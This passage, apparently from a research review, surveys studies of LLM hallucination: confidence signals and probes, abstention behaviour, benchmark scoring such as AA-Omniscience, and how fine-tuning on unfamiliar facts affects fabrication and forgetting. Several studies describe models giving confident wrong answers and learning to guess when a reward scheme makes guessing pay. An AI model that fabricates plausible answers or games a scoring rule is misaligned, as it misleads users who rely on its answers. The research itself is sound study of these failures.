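*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) offers a fairer test by separating two kinds of error. A model may say Barack Obama was born in Chicago, rather than Honolulu, because his name often appears near Chicago in text. The paper calls this an associated hallucination because the error draws on something the model learned about Obama. If a model has learned nothing about a person and gives a common city as the birthplace, the paper calls the error unassociated.

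Researchers asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 questions about the father, mother, spouse or birth date of real people. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the point where the model produces its answer, and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. They counted the error as associated if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

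They then measured how well each signal separated correct answers from each kind of error. These are the AUROC figures for Llama:

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Agreement between five answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Probe at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe at the end of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 |

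Every signal worked well when the model had little relevant information. When an error followed a real association, the model's probability was no better than chance, and even the best probe was weak. Mistral's results were similar.

Part of this gap follows from how Cheang and colleagues defined the groups. They selected associated errors for depending heavily on the name, so a signal that measures this dependence could hardly separate them from correct answers. The result still matters in practice because these errors are numerous and become more common as subjects become better known. They made up about 1% of Llama's errors about the people least viewed on Wikipedia and 29% of its errors about the most viewed. A developer who tests a confidence signal mainly on obscure people will therefore overestimate how well it works on people the model partly knows.

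### Confident errors on facts the model knows

A model can also be confidently wrong about something it has just answered correctly. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each trivia question six times. They kept the questions a model got right every time and asked them again after changing the rest of the prompt, such as by adding an instruction. Even ordinary changes caused errors. Llama 3.1 8B named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when told to be truthful and accurate. Across all the prompts, the models got 4–6% of these questions wrong in one set and 7–14% in another.

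To check that the models still held the right answers, Simhi and colleagues steered the models' activity towards the pattern typical of correct answers. This corrected 13–21% of the errors on questions the models had previously answered correctly, but only 5–7% of the errors on questions they had never got right.

Simhi and colleagues tried three measures of confidence: the probability of the first token, the gap between the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy. In each case they set the cut-off for high confidence where it best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions came with high confidence, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. These confident errors probably affect no more than about 5% of the questions a model otherwise knows, but a rule that abstains at low confidence doesn't catch them. Probes of internal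 activity caught more of them than confidence-based methods did, and training a probe on extra examples of confident errors helped a little further.

In *HACK*, fewer than 6% of the questions received between one and five correct answers out of six, and Simhi and colleagues set these aside. Gekhman and colleagues had found that their model answered 40% of questions correctly only some of the time. They used a different model and different questions, but they also drew 170 answers per question and varied the examples in the prompt, while *HACK* asked each question the same way all six times. If a model gets a question right until someone rewords the instructions, Gekhman and colleagues' broader test would count the fact as partly known. Many of the confident errors in *HACK* may therefore involve partly known facts, even though the study classes them as known.

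### Whether confidence causes abstention

Researchers measure all of these signals from outside the model. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* asks whether models use anything like them when deciding to abstain. The researchers turned SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple-choice questions and recorded each model's confidence. They then asked the same questions with abstention as a fifth option.

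GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted whether it abstained in the second much better than the difficulty or wording of the question did. It abstained about half the time when its confidence was 77%. But it was not good at choosing when to abstain. When it couldn't abstain, it got 63.7% of the questions right and 36.3% wrong. When it could, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on the rest. It gave up almost 34 correct answers per 100 questions to avoid 23 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.5 times the credit for a correct one.

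To test for a causal effect, the researchers computed the difference between Gemma 3 27B's internal activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added it to or subtracted it from the model's activity on new questions. Abstention ranged from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high. Accuracy on the questions it answered changed much less, from 59.2% to 53.7%.

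This is good evidence that something resembling confidence affects abstention. But the researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. A direction built from that gap partly encodes the tendency to abstain, so its effect on abstention is less surprising. The first-round result avoids this problem because the model had no option to abstain when the researchers measured its confidence. However, none of the study's controls measured how familiar the subject was, so the confidence that predicted abstention may have come partly from the subject's name.

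The researchers also showed each model its own answer and asked how likely that answer was to be correct, on a ten-step scale from "no chance" to "almost certain". This stated confidence was worse than the answer's probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, but in all four models it helped predict abstention even after controlling for that probability. So a model's decision to abstain can depend on a self-assessment that is a relatively poor guide to whether its answer is right.

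### What each signal reads and costs

No signal here measures correctness alone, but they differ in how much they depend on the particular answer:

| Signal | What it mainly reads | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of activity, or a familiarity probe | Whether the model recognises the subject | Part of one pass over the question; needs access to the model's internals, and labelled names to set up |
| Probability of the answer | How strongly the model associates the answer with the question, whether or not it is true | Almost nothing, if the provider reveals probabilities |
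| Stated confidence | A self-assessment that only partly overlaps with the answer's probability | One extra request; works with any model |
| Agreement between answers | Whether the answer is stable from one try to the next | Five or more answers, and a way to group them by meaning |
| Probe trained on right and wrong answers | A mixture of recall and correctness, depending on the training examples | Access to internals, and labelled answers for each model |

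For a model that meets many unfamiliar names, the simplest useful step is to check recognition first, then use a search tool for questions about unfamiliar names or decline to answer them. Bielik's signals would support such a check, although its behaviour does not. The questions that pass would need a signal that depends on the answer. Agreement is the natural choice for facts the model gets right only sometimes, while a probe trained on confident errors is better for mistakes it repeats. No one has tested this combination on questions sorted by how well a model knows the answer.

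A direct test of whether a signal tracks the answer would hold the name constant by asking several questions about each person and calculating AUROC separately for each person. The closest to this is the comparison of right and wrong answers among Bielik's famous athletes, but it used only one question per athlete.

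## Allowing for model size, post-training and reasoning

A confidence signal or threshold that works for one model may fail for another, because a larger model knows different facts and later training changes how readily a model answers. OpenAI's Māori example rests on the assumption that a larger model partly knows the answers to more questions, but greater size can also move questions out of that partly known group.

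Suppose 100 facts are ranked from most to least famous. A small model knows the first 20, partly knows the next 20 and knows none of the other 60. A larger model knows the first 45, partly knows the next 20 and knows none of the last 35. Moving from the small model to the larger one, the number of partly known facts would fall from 20 to zero on a test of the 40 most famous facts, but rise from zero to 20 on a test of the other 60.

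Whether larger models find abstention easier therefore depends on the questions, but most studies report one score for all of them. None of the studies in this section sorts questions by how often each model answers them correctly, though two draw related distinctions. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits some of its results by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page, and *KGHaluBench* separates recognising a subject from knowing its details. The others show how size and training affect confidence or abstention overall, which is only indirect evidence about questions a model partly knows.

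### Early results on size

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) introduced two measures that researchers still use. P(True) is the probability a model gives to "true" when it judges an answer it has proposed. P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, as predicted from the question alone by an extra output trained on the model's past successes and failures. P(True) improved with model size. P(IK) also worked well on familiar kinds of task, but it was poorly calibrated on new ones.

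A judgement made after answering can draw on the answer as well as the question. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared judgements made before and after answering in current models and found the later ones better in most subjects. In mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6's AUROC rose from 0.50 before answering to 0.79 after. The gains were modest for factual recall, probably because a recalled name gives a model much less to check than a worked solution does.

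Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that larger and more heavily tuned models avoided fewer questions than early models, which often avoided those they could not answer, and more often gave plausible wrong answers. Size and tuning changed together in many of these comparisons, so the trend is not good evidence about size alone.

### What AA-Omniscience measures

*AA-Omniscience*, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, covers far more models. For the first version, Jackson and colleagues used an AI agent to write 6,000 questions from authoritative sources, on 42 topics in areas such as law, health, business and software. The agent also removed ambiguous questions and kept the set hard for leading models. Models answer without a search tool, under instructions that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

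The main score is

index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions.

This sets the penalty for an error at 1 point, so a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. Always abstaining scores 0, and only three of the 36 models in the first version scored higher. The table shows four of those 36, along with two models from 2026. The shares of wrong answers and some of the other figures are calculated from the published ones.

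| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate (wrong, out of questions not answered correctly) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 49% | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 22% | 63.6% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 24% | 72.6% | 43 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku scored higher than GPT-5 on the index with less than half as many correct answers. It lost fewer points because it gave fewer answers, although those answers were no more reliable. Both models were wrong in 56–58% of the answers they gave, excluding partly correct ones.

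Jackson and colleagues found that, among models with published sizes, accuracy rose with size but the hallucination rate did not reliably fall. Nemotron Nano 9B V2, a small model from Nvidia, scored better on the index than others of similar or larger size, so how a developer trains a model evidently matters a good deal too.

The hallucination rate can mislead. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5 but had a higher hallucination rate, which left the index unchanged. Fable 5.1 also had a higher hallucination rate than Claude 4.1 Opus from the year before (73% versus 49%), but it gave fewer wrong answers (24 per 100 questions versus 31). There were far fewer questions it couldn't answer correctly, but it gave wrong answers to most of them instead of abstaining.

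One possible explanation is that the questions a strong model still misses are mostly ones it partly knows, and these are the hardest to decline. Another is that the newer model is more willing to answer everything. Deciding between them would require asking the model each question many times and sorting the failures by how often it answered each question correctly, but each question was asked only once in this test.

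### Current scores and a quirk in the weighting

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis dropped questions that had become too easy. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, with an index of 67 and 79% of answers correct, which implies about 12% wrong and a hallucination rate near 57%. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, at 8%.

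LFM3's result fits the Māori example, since a small model that lacks most of the facts can decline most of the questions. But the support is weak, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero even if it could not distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't. Gemini 4's rate was also lower than LFM3's, so a low rate does not require a small model.

The company also uses these results in its overall ranking of models. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy counts for 10% of the ranking score, and 1 minus the hallucination rate for another 5%. This weighting can lower a very accurate model's score when it correctly answers questions it used to decline. Suppose Fable 5.2 did this for 1% of the questions. Its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%, adding 0.10 points to its overall score. But its 12% of wrong answers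 would now be divided by 20% instead of 21%, which would raise its hallucination rate from 57% to 60% and subtract 0.14 points.

### Size and plausible inventions

In a more controlled comparison, *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave models coding requests that no one could fulfil. Some were impossible in theory, and others called for nonexistent software packages with plausible names. The smallest models fabricated on 84% of the theoretically impossible requests, and the largest on 32%. But the largest models still fabricated 85% of the time when asked to use invented JavaScript and Rust packages.

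Even the largest model in the study, DeepSeek-V3.2 with 671 billion parameters, accepted every invented JavaScript and Rust package. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models offer the cleanest comparison because they share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. Each fabricated answers to 46% of all requests. The larger one fabricated slightly less often on theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%) and about as often on plausible inventions (80% against 79%).

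Larger models can apparently work out more often that a task is impossible, but this helps little when the only clue is that they don't remember a plausible name. These packages are unknown to every model, so the result concerns familiarity more than partial knowledge. In *KGHaluBench*, which used real subjects, larger models were much better at identifying the subject but improved less on its details. The two tests suggest that larger models still have partial knowledge, but of more obscure details.

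### Errors that accumulate in long answers

A model that writes several paragraphs has to decide at each new claim whether to continue. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) checked the claims in long responses from 11 models in three families. It estimated how often claims were unsupported at the start of a response, and by what proportion that rate rose by the end. The table below gives the estimates for the Qwen3 family on one set of questions, with the last two columns calculated from the others.

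| Parameters | Unsupported at the start | Relative rise | Unsupported at the end | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63% | 14% | 72% | 9 |
| 1.7 billion | 38% | 49% | 57% | 19 |
| 4 billion | 27% | 87% | 49% | 23 |
| 8 billion | 21% | 97% | 42% | 20 |
| 14 billion | 19% | 82% | 34% | 15 |
| 32 billion | 11% | 153% | 28% | 17 |

On these figures, each larger model made fewer unsupported claims than the one before it, both at the start and at the end, although the paper opens by declaring that bigger models are less reliable. The relative decline in reliability did grow with model size, but partly because a model that starts with a high rate of unsupported claims has little room to get worse. On another set of questions, 97% of the smallest model's claims were unsupported from the start, so its rate could not have risen by more than about 3%. Measured in percentage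 points, the decline shows no steady trend above 0.6 billion parameters.

The odds of an unsupported claim rose 1.5-fold over the course of a response in the smallest model and 3.1-fold in the largest, which still needs explaining. Chakrabarti argues that mistakes lead to more mistakes because a false claim, once written, becomes part of the text the model must continue. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the next claim was unsupported 29% of the time after a supported one and about 50% after an unsupported one. In the smallest model, the rates were 74% and about 80%.

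Partial knowledge could produce the same pattern without any such chain reaction. If a model gives its best-known facts about a subject first, it will run out of them as it continues, and a larger model's accuracy can drop further because it starts higher. Some parts of a subject are also harder than others, so unsupported claims will cluster. Chakrabarti partly controls for this by including only responses with both supported and unsupported claims, but the parts of a single response can still differ in difficulty.

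An experiment by Chakrabarti gives the chain-reaction account some support. Chakrabarti compared each model's next-word probabilities with those of a stronger model, and adjusted them where the two disagreed sharply. This reduced unsupported claims in the rest of the response by 35–74%. The correction drew on the stronger model's knowledge, so it is unclear how much the smaller model could have reduced these claims alone.

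The results for semantic entropy, which measures disagreement between samples, are more worrying for developers who rely on that signal. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it averaged 0.26 at the first unsupported claim in a run and 0.17 at the later claims, which were more than twice as common. A model that checks only its finished response misses its best chance to stop, because the first false claim is the easiest to catch.

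### A model trained to know less

If little knowledge makes abstention easy, a model built to hold few facts should be good at it. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) trained such models by replacing most names in the pretraining text with placeholders such as "PERSON184", and trained an ordinary model on the original text for comparison. With no documents to consult, the ordinary 3-billion-parameter model answered 40% of one set of factual questions correctly, and its placeholder-trained counterpart answered 4%.

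The models with few facts abstained more than ordinary models and had better-calibrated confidence. When Cohen and colleagues gave both kinds of model Wikipedia passages with questions from the standard Natural Questions set, the models with few facts abstained on 19% of the questions and scored 44.9, while the ordinary models abstained on 11% and scored 35.7. After both kinds had extra training in abstention, about 74% of the answers from the models with few facts were correct, compared with 53% for the ordinary models.

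None of this tests the Māori claim. The retrieval and calibration experiments supplied the relevant text, so a model had to judge whether the text contained the answer. The abstention training must have supplied it too, because after it the 3-billion-parameter model with few facts answered 31% of the questions correctly, which is impossible for a model that gets 4% right from memory. A test of the claim would remove the text and count how often each model declines to answer.

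Even that test would need careful interpretation, because Cohen and colleagues also replace the names in each question before the model sees it. Whatever the model knows, it sees no familiar names that could stop it from refusing. If it abstained well, the reason might be the lack of familiar names rather than a lack of knowledge.

### What post-training does to confidence

Pretraining tends to produce fairly well-calibrated probabilities, and later training tends to make them less well calibrated. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites Kadavath and colleagues and OpenAI's GPT-4 report among the early evidence for this. It also describes a possible cause, which is that the models used to score responses during reinforcement learning often give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they are correct.

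Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, measured the change at successive training stages in four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the gap between the models' average confidence and their accuracy grew by about 9 percentage points between supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, which trains a model to favour the better of two responses. Moon notes that the models Kadavath and colleagues tested after reinforcement learning looked badly calibrated, but the researchers easily corrected this by adjusting the temperature, a single number that makes all the probabilities more or less extreme.

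Huang and colleagues studied wrong answers given with near certainty, which are harder to repair. They put 22,267 factual questions to matched pairs of models, one from before post-training and one from after. They counted an answer as near-certain if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 95%. Post-training multiplied the number of near-certain errors by 10 to 35.

They also followed one model, Llama 3.1 8B, through the stages of a public training recipe called Tülu 3. The last column is calculated from the other two:

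| Stage | Near-certain and right | Near-certain and wrong | Share of near-certain answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| Preference tuning | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning with checked answers | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Near-certain errors became almost 14 times as common. The final model gave about four times as many near-certain answers, and although most were right, each was about three times as likely to be wrong. An answer with three word-pieces can pass the cut-off for near-certainty with an overall probability of only 86%, so an error rate of 13% is close to the highest a model with accurate confidence could have.

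The exact multiples are not very reliable, because the paper's tables are inconsistent. One table lists 97 near-certain errors for Mistral 7B before post-training and 1,366 after, with accuracy falling, while another lists 63 and 1,630, with accuracy rising. Still, near-certain errors multiplied in every table.

The cause of the increase in near-certain errors is less settled than Huang and colleagues suggest. They attribute most of it to the changed parameters because many of the errors remained when they retested the tuned models without the usual chat formatting. But by their counts, only about half of the increase remained in Mistral 7B, a third in Qwen3 8B and 15% in Llama 3 8B. Formatting therefore accounts for about half of the increase in Mistral 7B and most of it in the other two models.

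Near-certain errors were most common for subjects with between 10 and 10,000 page views a month, and less common above or below that range. This is some evidence that such errors peak when a model has partial knowledge, although the range is wide enough to include many subjects that a small model has almost no knowledge of.

The other result is that when Mistral 7B made a near-certain error on a trivia question, the first word-piece of the right answer was among its top five candidates 46% of the time, compared with 21% for errors about more obscure subjects. In many of the trivia errors, the model apparently had some trace of the right answer but was still nearly certain of the wrong one. Asking again often fails to expose this kind of mistake, since 68% of near-certain errors came back unchanged on repeated tries.

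Post-training doesn't always make confidence less useful. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained one 7-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems in three ways: by imitating a stronger model's correct solutions, by reinforcement learning, and by on-policy distillation, in which the stronger model guides the weaker model's own attempts word by word. They then measured the model's confidence before and after it reasoned.

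Before reasoning, the distilled model's confidence best predicted which problems it would solve, with an average AUROC of 0.64. The reinforcement-learning model's AUROC was 0.32, so it tended to be more confident on the problems it would fail. After reasoning, voting among only the most confident tenth of solutions raised the reinforcement-learning model's accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, but lowered accuracy by about 5 points in the other two models.

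Developers should therefore retest a confidence signal after each round of training, at the point where the system will use it. Li and colleagues used mathematics problems and did not test factual recall. A model that fails a hard problem may have made a mistake in applying a method it knows, which is a different kind of partial knowledge from a half-remembered fact.

### Separating knowledge from willingness to answer

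Post-training can also change how often a model abstains without changing its knowledge much. In the SimpleQA results that Kalai and colleagues published, OpenAI's o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22%, so the two appear to have about the same amount of knowledge. But o4-mini answered almost every question, while GPT-5-thinking-mini answered only 48%.

A third quantity is how well a model chooses which questions to answer. If GPT-5-thinking-mini knew as much as o4-mini and chose at random which 48% of questions to answer, it would have got about 12% of all questions right. It got 22% right, so it mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. It still answered too many questions for a penalty of 1 point per error, since only 46% of its answers were right. With that penalty, it scores −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini scores −51.

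The two models differ in more than their willingness to answer, so this is only an estimate. Moon changed willingness within the same models by adding one line to the prompt, which instructed them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain". All the models had already been told to abstain if their chance of being right was below 75%. On average, they abstained on 20% of the questions without the added line and 91% with it.

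The extra line gave the models no information about the questions, yet it raised abstention by 71 points. When forced to answer, the models got between 35% and 61% right, so with the line they must have given up correct answers on at least a quarter of the questions. Once the line was there, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than 1 point.

A high abstention rate is thus poor evidence that a model can tell what it knows from what it doesn't. Moon drew half of the questions evenly from ten levels of popularity, which would work well for testing the middle levels, but the main results combine all ten.

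### Whether reasoning helps

Reasoning before answering changes which facts a model partly knows. In the tests by Calderon and colleagues, it helped the strongest models recall many facts that they had stored but could not retrieve directly. With reasoning, a model nearly always gets some questions right that it otherwise gets right only occasionally. A fair comparison of abstention with and without reasoning therefore has to sort the questions separately for each setting.

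Two studies from 2025 suggest that reasoning training makes models worse at abstaining. *AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko and colleagues, tested models on questions that have no proper answer, such as those with false premises or missing information, and found that reasoning training reduced abstention. Song and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems made models much less likely to refuse unsolvable ones. A model should decline such questions however much it knows. It could become worse at noticing that a problem lacks a necessary number and still be just as good at noticing that it doesn't know someone's birthday, so these results may not apply to gaps in a model's knowledge.

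Newer results on factual questions are mixed, and several suggest the opposite. Kalai and colleagues report that GPT-5 hallucinates less when it reasons. In *HalluHard*, GPT-5.2 abstained more with reasoning, but DeepSeek's models did not. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 got 77% right at its "high" reasoning setting and 79% at its maximum, and its index rose from 64 to 67. The extra reasoning added correct answers without adding wrong ones, although differences this small could partly be chance.

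The training reward probably matters more than reasoning itself. *CALIBER* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to report accurate confidence both before and after it reasons. The training used mathematics problems, but calibration also improved on science questions and on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. On SimpleQA, the models answered only about 5% of questions correctly. A rival method had lower calibration error there, but the *CALIBER* method was better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, which matters more for abstention.

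## Adding new facts by fine-tuning without teaching fabrication

When developers fine-tune a model on questions and correct answers, some of the answers are facts the model did not learn in pretraining. In a 2023 talk, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that such examples teach a model to make things up, even though the answers are true. There is much better evidence for a different problem, which researchers have since shown: learning new facts this way can make a model lose facts it already knew.

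### Schulman's hypothesis

The Decoder, a technology news site, reported two examples from the talk. If a model already knows that *Star Wars* is science fiction, training it to name the film's genre only teaches it to answer with what it knows. But if developers train it to name the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the title, *Solo*, was not in the pretraining text, the model learns to answer without knowing. The people who write the training examples can't easily avoid this, because they don't know which facts the model holds.

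In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Goldberg (2023) argued that training a model on an example whose answer it doesn't know can affect it in two ways. The model may memorise that one answer, which Goldberg considered harmless, or it may learn to produce a plausible answer whether or not it knows the right one. Reinforcement learning should discourage this second effect, because most answers the model makes up are wrong and would score poorly. Goldberg expected the problem to be particularly serious when developers train a model to copy a stronger model's responses. The weaker model would learn to answer questions that only the stronger one can answer, and perhaps to decline some that only the weaker one can answer.

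One reader of Goldberg's post argued that the hypothesis holds only if fine-tuning changes how the model uses its stored facts without changing the facts themselves. If training adjusts every parameter, the reader said, the model can learn that the film is called *Solo*, as it would have in pretraining. Another reader pointed to OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which Schulman co-wrote, where models hallucinated less after supervised fine-tuning. But that comparison covered tasks such as summarising, where the prompt contains the facts, so it has little bearing on answers from memory.

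The hypothesis also assumes that the model has some internal sign of whether it knows an answer. Without one, it could not tell the *Star Wars* and *Solo* examples apart, so no choice of training examples could teach it to treat them differently. Schulman thought models have such a sign, at least for simple questions, and research on recognition and confidence signals mostly supports this.

### How new facts displaced old ones in PaLM 2

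Gekhman and colleagues tested how new facts affect the PaLM 2 model whose knowledge they had sorted into four categories. They fine-tuned it on equal-sized sets of questions about 12 kinds of relation, such as where a place is. They varied the share of Unknown examples and drew the rest from the other three categories, which they grouped as Known. They stopped training either when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked or when the model had learned practically all its examples, and then tested the fine-tuned models on new questions about the same kinds of relation.

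The models learned Unknown examples much more slowly than Known ones. When half the training examples were Known and half Unknown, test accuracy peaked once the model had learned most of the Known examples and only a few of the Unknown ones. As it memorised the rest, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. If training stopped at the peak, removing the Unknown examples from the training set made little difference to accuracy.

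Across all the training sets and durations, a simple linear formula fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U.

Here K is the number of Known examples the model has learned, divided by the total number of examples, and U is the same for Unknown ones. In the half-and-half set, U can rise to 0.5, which should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. This matches the measured fall. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy.

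On seven relations that were not in the training data, the effects were smaller but in the same direction (+3.2 for Known examples and −3.0 for Unknown ones). Learning where unfamiliar places are could therefore make the model worse at naming the founders of organisations.

A formula of this kind can't establish cause by itself, because models learn more Unknown examples the longer they train, and long training can do harm for other reasons. Models trained on a single category help to rule this out. The table gives their accuracy in per cent:

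| Trained only on | All questions, at the peak | All questions, after full training | HighlyKnown questions, after full training | MaybeKnown questions, after full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 | 58.8 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 | 68.2 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 | 55.8 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 | 36.6 |

Long training lowered the accuracy of the HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown models by less than a point, but that of the Unknown model by almost 12 points. The Unknown model ended up missing nearly half of the questions that PaLM 2 had always got right.

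The best training examples were the MaybeKnown ones, which the model answers correctly only some of the time. Training on HighlyKnown facts alone preserved those facts but left the model about 10 points worse on MaybeKnown questions. After long training, the WeaklyKnown examples behaved more like Unknown ones, as one would expect if some were labeled WeaklyKnown only because the model guessed correctly by luck.

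None of these models ever abstained. They gave false answers to nearly all the Unknown questions whatever the training set, so the error rate on those questions had almost no room to rise. The number of false answers rose on questions the model used to get right. Gekhman and colleagues define hallucination as this kind of error in an appendix, but many people have read the result as confirming Schulman's hypothesis, which it could not test.

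### What models do on unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, came closer to testing it, because they allowed models to abstain and counted what happened on unfamiliar questions. They proposed that a model which can't connect a question to its answer can still reduce its training error by finding one response, or mix of responses, that does as well as possible on all such questions at once. They write this blind guess as

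P_unf = argmin over P of Σ loss(P, sᵢ),

where the sum covers the unfamiliar training examples, sᵢ is the target response or reward for each one, and P ignores the question. In supervised fine-tuning, P_unf is just the mix of responses attached to the unfamiliar examples. The hypothesis is that the model falls back on this mix whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

Kang and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions. They trained two models on unfamiliar questions. The right answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D for the first model and were always B or C for the second. On familiar test questions, both models favoured the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards 25% for each letter, while the second model's moved towards 50% B and 50% C, even when the answer was A or D.

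For open questions from TriviaQA, they measured familiarity by drawing 12 answers from the original model and counting the wrong ones. They then fine-tuned three models:

- With the true answer to every question, the model gave more and more wrong answers as questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" in place of the answers to unfamiliar questions, it increasingly gave that response instead.
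- With the same number of "I don't know" labels placed without regard to familiarity, its rate of abstention did not depend on familiarity.

The last model serves as a control. It was trained to abstain as often as the second model, so the second model's better choices must have come from which examples had the label. Partly known questions fell in the middle of the scale, where the second model shifted gradually from answering to abstaining.

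Reinforcement learning gave a similar result, and it did not automatically discourage fabrication as Goldberg had hoped it would. In one version, a correct answer earned 2 points, while an error or an abstention lost 3. A random guess on a four-option question then averages −1.75 points, which is better than abstaining, and the model learned to guess on unfamiliar questions. In another version, abstaining scored 0, so answering had the higher expected score only when the chance of being right was above 60%. That model learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions. Goldberg had suggested a reward like this, with abstention scored between a correct answer and an error, but warned that it was hard to get right.

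For long answers, developers often use another model to judge which claims are true, and it has the same weakness. Kang and colleagues found that when all of a judge's unfamiliar training examples were true, it learned to rate unfamiliar false statements as true too. Reinforcement learning with such a judge rewards fabrication. The researchers therefore trained more conservative judges that avoided overrating unfamiliar claims, and models trained with these judges wrote more accurate biographies and plot summaries.

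In a small experiment, Gekhman and colleagues took the training set that was half Known and half Unknown and replaced the answers to the Unknown questions with "I don't know". The model trained on it answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. That is about 36 right and 22 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong for the model trained on the real answers, so relabelling removed about 35 wrong answers and seven right ones. Training for longer also stopped reducing the accuracy of the model's answers, although the model answered slightly fewer questions.

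These experiments show that developers can strongly influence fabrication on unfamiliar questions through the responses they attach to unfamiliar training examples. They are weaker evidence that adding unfamiliar facts makes fabrication more likely, because Kang and colleagues compared different labels for unfamiliar examples rather than training with and without them. The natural comparison would be with a model trained only to answer familiar questions, which also hasn't been trained to abstain and might fabricate just as often.

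### Newer tests of what a model forgets

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the 2024 experiment on open models. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, on 8,000 HighlyKnown facts and 8,000 Unknown ones, then tested it on other HighlyKnown facts. Accuracy peaked at 93% within the first two passes through the data, as the model learned the format, then fell to 78% as it learned the Unknown facts. When they left out the Unknown facts, accuracy stayed stable and ended at 96%.

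Two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, ended 11–12 points below versions trained only on known facts. So the damage is not limited to PaLM or very small models, but nobody has published the same test on a current frontier model.

Accuracy fell more on partly known facts. In the small model, it fell from about 64% to 43% on MaybeKnown facts, while on HighlyKnown facts it fell about 13 points from its level before training. In the larger models, accuracy on MaybeKnown facts fell 18–19 points. Fine-tuning on new facts can thus turn a topic the model knew thoroughly into one it partly knows, which makes it harder for the model to abstain well on that topic. Kaplan and colleagues measured whether the model could produce an answer, so some of the missing facts may still be stored in its parameters but be harder to recall.

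WeaklyKnown facts were an exception. The model answered about 15–17% of them correctly before training and 14% after learning the new facts, but only 4–5% after training on HighlyKnown facts alone. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that training only on easily recalled facts makes harder ones less accessible. Whatever the cause, leaving out every unfamiliar fact can also make a model worse at recalling facts it barely knows.

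They also trained the small Qwen model on ordinary instruction data, in which facts are scattered through all kinds of responses. They used 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of responses generated by an OpenAI model. Schulman had named Alpaca as a case where a smaller model would learn to hallucinate by copying a larger one. Accuracy on known facts rose from 82% to 87% after three passes, then fell to 80% after five. That was 7.4 points below the peak but only 2.6 points below the starting point, or about six of the 229 test questions. The practical harm was much smaller than in the experiment with 8,000 new facts, and it is fairly uncertain.

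### A little of a wholly new kind of fact

Dang and colleagues used invented people to control which facts a model had seen. Each person had a birth year, a death year, a degree subject and a university. They trained the baseline model, again Qwen2.5-1.5B, on questions about people it already knew. In other versions, they replaced the questions about one attribute, such as the degree subject, with questions about people the model had never seen.

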